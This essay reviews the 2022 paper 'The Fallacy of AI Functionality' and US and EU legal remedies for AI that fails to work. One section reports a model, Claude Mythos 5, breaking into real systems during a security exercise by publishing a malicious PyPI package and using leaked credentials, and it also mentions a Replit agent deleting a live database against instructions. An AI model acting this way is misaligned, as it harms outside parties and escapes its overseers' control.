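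"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" accepts that different people expect different things of a product. It responds that performance is often easier to measure than other harms, and that it addresses "easier questions of basic functionality" rather than rare mistakes. Its third premise fits that narrower focus well. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition pilot that had a reported error rate of 100%, and people can object to that without a theory of fairness. For systems that partly work, the argument supports a weaker rule, which is to find out how well a system does its job, and for whom, before weighing anything else.

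### Whether it is too early to fear losing control of AI

Raji and colleagues apply their argument to the fear that an autonomous system will become too intelligent for humans to control. They call this fear "extremely premature". In 2022 they considered it uncontroversial that such a system was a long way off. They also thought the fear assumes that the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective, and that the main difficulty is therefore choosing a good one. If the danger is that AI will work too well, they wrote, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

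This reasoning conflates two meanings of "work". A system can work by doing the job its developers or users want done, or by being good at getting things done, whether or not anybody wanted them. Loss of control requires only the second. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, worry both that developers may choose bad objectives and that a capable system may not follow the objective they chose. An industry that cannot make its systems carry out stated objectives therefore has more reason to fear losing control, as long as the systems are capable. In 2022 it was easy to doubt that they were. The authors could cite a Google search on what to do during a seizure that returned a list of things not to do.

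That doubt is no longer reasonable. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

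In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money for the number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

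Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. It changed its view after later experiments, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and added clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

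These events were far less serious than an AI permanently escaping human control. The models kept to their assigned task, did not try to hide their actions, and ran without the cyber safeguards that protect released versions. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But the company learned of three of them only by searching about 141,000 records afterwards, and that search missed the fourth, from January 2026.

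A misconfigured test is the kind of mundane failure the 2022 paper describes, and "missing safety features" is one of its subclasses of engineering failure. The paper's classification therefore still applies, but its dismissal of fears about control does not, because the harm came from a model that was skilled enough to attack real companies and did not behave as its developers intended. Concern about this harm is not criti-hype, since the package reached real computers.

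A system can therefore be capable, unreliable and dangerous at once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between capability and reliability in 15 models acting as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. One of their twelve measures, consistency of outcome, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes when the agent runs the same task several times. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability.

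Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average. They mention an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A less capable tool could not have done this, because nobody would have trusted it with the database.

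Chatbots show a similar mixture when they answer factual questions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, places GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models, both overall and in factual knowledge. Yet at maximum effort the model has a "hallucination rate" of 59%, which is how often it answers anyway when it lacks the correct answer. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol is 55%.

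OpenAI's figures for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, from a different test, were far lower. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. A buyer who judged the model by OpenAI's claims would have had two different standards that day, which supports Raji and colleagues' doubts about defining functionality by a vendor's claims.

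The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, but it describes a combination of strength and weakness that the 2022 argument overlooked.

### How scholars have used the argument

In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) relies on the paper for her claim that people trust AI systems without good evidence that they are reliable. She repeats its four classes of failure, adds that misleading sales claims make the other three more dangerous, and calls for "severe" testing before use. But she also reports that the paper found the functionality assumption in the vast majority of work on AI, and that the assumption was generally unsupported. Raji and colleagues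 gave examples of the assumption and collected cases of failure, but they didn't measure how common the assumption is or how often it lacks support.

Bender also calls AI a "parlor trick", because chatbots manipulate the form of language and users imagine a mind behind it. This may explain why people overrate fluent systems, but it is a poor way to judge what current systems can do. Mythos 5, for example, got into a company's database, whether or not it understood anything.

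In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Maanas Sharma (2024) built on the class of impossible tasks. He called systems that attempt them "Impossible AI", such as software for reading emotions, predicting crime or inferring sexuality from faces, and used the category to argue for regulation in the United States. He concedes that these classifications may be contentious and does not defend them case by case. Raji and colleagues had likewise conceded that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds. Some researchers on emotion recognition, for example, accept that current systems perform worse for certain age groups but think better development could fix this. To persuade them, a critic would have to show that the task itself makes no sense, which is harder than showing that a particular product performs badly.

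## Legal and organisational remedies for AI that does not work

Raji and colleagues wanted people to treat AI harms as product failures because they could then use existing laws on faulty goods and false advertising. Someone who calls an algorithm unfair may instead have to argue about how far discrimination law extends, or wait for new legislation. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they wrote. They discuss US law but expect most other jurisdictions to have equivalents.

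| Area of law | Who can act | What they must show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state officials under similar state laws | A misleading claim that matters to consumers, whether or not the company meant to deceive | An order to stop, often with long-term monitoring and fines for new violations |
| Unfair practices | The FTC; officials in many states | Likely substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | The same |
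| Product liability | Anyone the product injures | A defect that made the product unsafe | Damages from the maker or seller |
| Warranty | The buyer and some third parties | A product unfit for its ordinary purpose, or for a particular purpose the seller knew of | Damages limited to roughly the value of the sale |
| Fraud | The victim; prosecutors in criminal cases | A knowing falsehood that the victim relied on in good faith | Compensation or repayment, sometimes punitive damages or criminal penalties |
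| Discrimination | People in the group the tool disadvantages; some agencies | Worse results for that group from a tool that does not predict what it should | Damages or a change of practice, depending on the statute |
| Due process | People subject to a government decision | An arbitrary decision | Usually a court order against the government body |

Several of these laws do little for the people AI failures hurt most. RealPage, a tenant-screening company, wrongly reported an arrest record for Davone Jackson, who lost a chance at low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Landlords buy these reports, so a warranty would compensate the landlord. Sellers can often disclaim implied warranties anyway. Fraud is hard to prove, and "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" acknowledges that its own examples do not clearly show it. Jackson's best claim was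 probably under a statute the paper does not list, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that sell background reports to take reasonable steps to make them accurate.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's power over deception extends to claims that a product's design merely implies. The FTC also expects advertisers to have evidence before they advertise. Debevoise's *Risks of Overselling Your AI* (2023), a law firm's guide, explains that advertisers need a "reasonable basis", typically the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that never tested its product can therefore break the law even if nobody proves that the product fails. This rule is well suited to AI because developers so often lack good evidence that their systems work.

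In February 2023, FTC staff told advertisers in *Keep your AI claims in check* that some AI products "might not even work as advertised". They added that a performance claim is deceptive if it holds only for certain users or conditions, and that a company cannot excuse a failure by calling its technology a "black box". The wording is close to Raji and colleagues', but the text does not name their paper, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of influence. Four months earlier, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had called for protection from "unsafe or ineffective systems". Kumar's adviser, Venkatasubramanian, helped write the *Blueprint*, but that does not show that the paper influenced it.

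The FTC (2025) lists a sweep against AI-powered fraud among its work up to January 2025. It had announced the sweep in September 2024, with cases that included one against DoNotPay, a company that sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. Others followed:

- Evolv sold AI weapons scanners to schools. In a November 2024 settlement over its claims about what they could detect, it agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.
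- Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, independent testing put it at 53% on general-purpose text, and the FTC alleged that the model had been fitted only to academic writing.
- Air AI, as DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) describes, allegedly told buyers that its tool could work autonomously and replace their employees.
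- Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total over an "Active Listening" marketing service that, the FTC (2026) alleged, they had falsely advertised.

These cases all concern what a company told its customers. If Workado had advertised its detector as 53% accurate, it could have sold the same product without deceiving anyone. A student whose teacher then used it to accuse them of cheating would have had no part in the sale. Shareholders face a similar limit, because a bad forecast is not in itself unlawful. When Zillow's price-prediction tool failed and the company wound down its home-buying business, investors sued over what it had told them about its prospects.

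The FTC's power over unfair practices can fill part of this gap, because it requires an injury rather than a false claim. In December 2023 the agency used it against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The shoppers harmed had not bought the system, and the FTC acted against the company that used it. Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* reports that Rite Aid must add safeguards to any such system and stop using it if the company cannot control the risks. This is the closest the FTC has come to treating malfunction as the offence. Raji and colleagues had warned that the unfairness power is more controversial than the power over deceptive practices.

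FTC enforcement depends heavily on who runs the agency. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to drop investigations and orders whose legal theories unduly burden AI innovation. Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI Washing Cases* presumed that plain deception cases would survive, and the Air AI and Cox cases support that. But in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, one of the targets of the 2024 sweep. Its complaint had been that Rytr's tool could write fake reviews, not that the tool failed to work.

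The FTC has also begun to use the word "accuracy" for a different purpose, proposing a policy in July 2026 on developers who suppress accurate outputs, partly in response to state laws. Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that technical errors and hallucinations would not automatically break the law, but deliberate, undisclosed changes to factual answers might. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), the only real enforcement case the FTC offered as an example was an ordinary one about misleading sales claims. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth. The proposal would do little for someone harmed by a system that simply works badly.

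The FTC has also done little about AI sold for impossible tasks, where a deception case should be easiest because no evidence could support the seller's claim. Sharma found in 2024 that no major policy from Congress or the executive branch had addressed such systems, and that the federal standards institute had defended some emotion recognition as "emerging experimental" work. The European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, though Sharma notes broad exemptions for law enforcement.

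### Product liability

A person injured by a defective product can sue its maker without having bought or even used it. That makes product liability the natural remedy for bystanders, yet Raji and colleagues reported that defective software had "never led to a products liability verdict". Courts had doubted that software counts as a product, and had left purely financial losses to contract law. A deeper difficulty, according to the legal scholar Bryan Choi, is that courts will struggle to say how much testing is enough, because nobody can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs.

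The claim about verdicts in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* was probably too strong when the paper came out. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a crash after an expert witness blamed the car's throttle software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and awarded about $243 million against the company. But in both cases the software was part of a car, which is clearly a product, and the paper had predicted less trouble with software inside a physical system.

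*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether software on its own can be a product. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling came from a trial court and does not bind other courts. It is also an awkward precedent for the argument about AI that does not work, because Garcia complained largely that the chatbot was too good at holding her son's attention.

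Raji and colleagues reply to Choi that a court should have no problem calling a system defective if it cannot do its basic job. They also point to the "malfunction doctrine", under which a plaintiff can use circumstantial evidence when a product fails at its obvious purpose. The doctrine works for a scanner that misses most weapons, but less well for a risk score, because even a useful model makes many wrong predictions and one person's bad result proves little.

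In such cases a court has to examine how the developers built the system instead of taking it as given, as Kumar, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian urged in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*. With Idaho's Medicaid formula, for example, a judge who asked about the design, and not only the budget figure it produced, would learn how little usable data the developers had and could then ask whether a reasonable developer would have stopped there.

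The revised EU Product Liability Directive will soon make some of this easier for European claimants. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Claimants must still have suffered a kind of harm the directive lists, such as injury, medically recognised psychological damage, or loss of property or personal data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not count on their own. A European wrongly accused of benefit fraud, as thousands of people were in Michigan, would usually have to rely on another law.

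### Discrimination, lending and due process

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. The company can defend itself by showing that the practice serves a legitimate need. Raji and colleagues argued that a hiring or lending model that predicts nothing serves no such need, so the plaintiff could win without any debate about how much unfairness an accurate model may justify.

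Kumar, Hines and Dickerson examined credit in detail in 2022. They found that computer scientists working on fairness often ignored the specific rules of US lending law, and that regulators had not told lenders whether to use the techniques those scientists were developing. They wanted the two groups to work on the same problem and saw opportunities for regulators to help.

Federal policy has since moved the other way. In August 2026 the FTC announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims "in any context", including under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also dropped its position that discrimination could be an unfair practice. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* adds that the agency modified three Biden-era settlements. The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate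 Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026), which also describes related steps by other federal agencies.

This change partly vindicates the 2022 strategy. The FTC can still object that a system falsely accuses shoppers, without mentioning race, so a complaint about malfunction can remain viable after a change of government when a complaint about bias does not. But the change closes one of the routes that "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" recommended, because lenders have to defend the validity of their models in a disparate-impact case only if somebody brings one.

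Due process has a better record against governments, which warranties and advertising law would not restrain. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that Idaho's Medicaid formula was arbitrary and violated the constitutional rights of the people whose budgets it set. The state's poor data and lack of testing were central to the case, so it closely fits Raji and colleagues' argument. However, private employers and landlords do not owe people constitutional due process.

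### Audits, certification and purchasing

Legal action usually comes after the harm. To catch failures earlier, Raji and colleagues recommend internal audits like those in aerospace, finance and medicine. They suggest borrowing a method in which engineers list the ways a system could fail, what each failure would cause and whether anyone would detect it. A consultancy can bring a fresher perspective to this work than the developer's own staff. Industry bodies can also write standards and certify products against them. Raji and colleagues point to existing safety standards for cars, aircraft and electronics as templates.

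Buyers can also make proof of performance a condition of purchase. This matters most when the people at risk are not the buyers, because the buyer may be the only one able to demand a test before use. The Home Office could have had an expert check the English-test results before it cancelled any visas. But a buyer may also have reasons to avoid checking. The 2022 paper cites Virginia Eubanks's account of Indiana, where the governor kept an automated welfare system under a $1.4 billion contract even though application denials had risen by 54%.

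*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* calls such self-regulation "far from adequate" because companies have a conflict of interest. Audit results seldom leave the company, and no general rule requires it to disclose them. Kumar and her co-authors expect organisations to take these steps more seriously when regulators are watching.

The newest commitments have the same weakness. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They also promised to set, by 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for controls meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Such controls address incidents like Claude Mythos 5's break-in more directly than anything in consumer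 law, but they do not address whether a hiring tool can pick good employees.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The five commitments that do have deadlines don't include publishing the auditors' findings. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the pledges. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms*, reported that his agency had opened an investigation into leading AI companies in September. He is therefore both policing the industry and helping to arrange its voluntary pledges.
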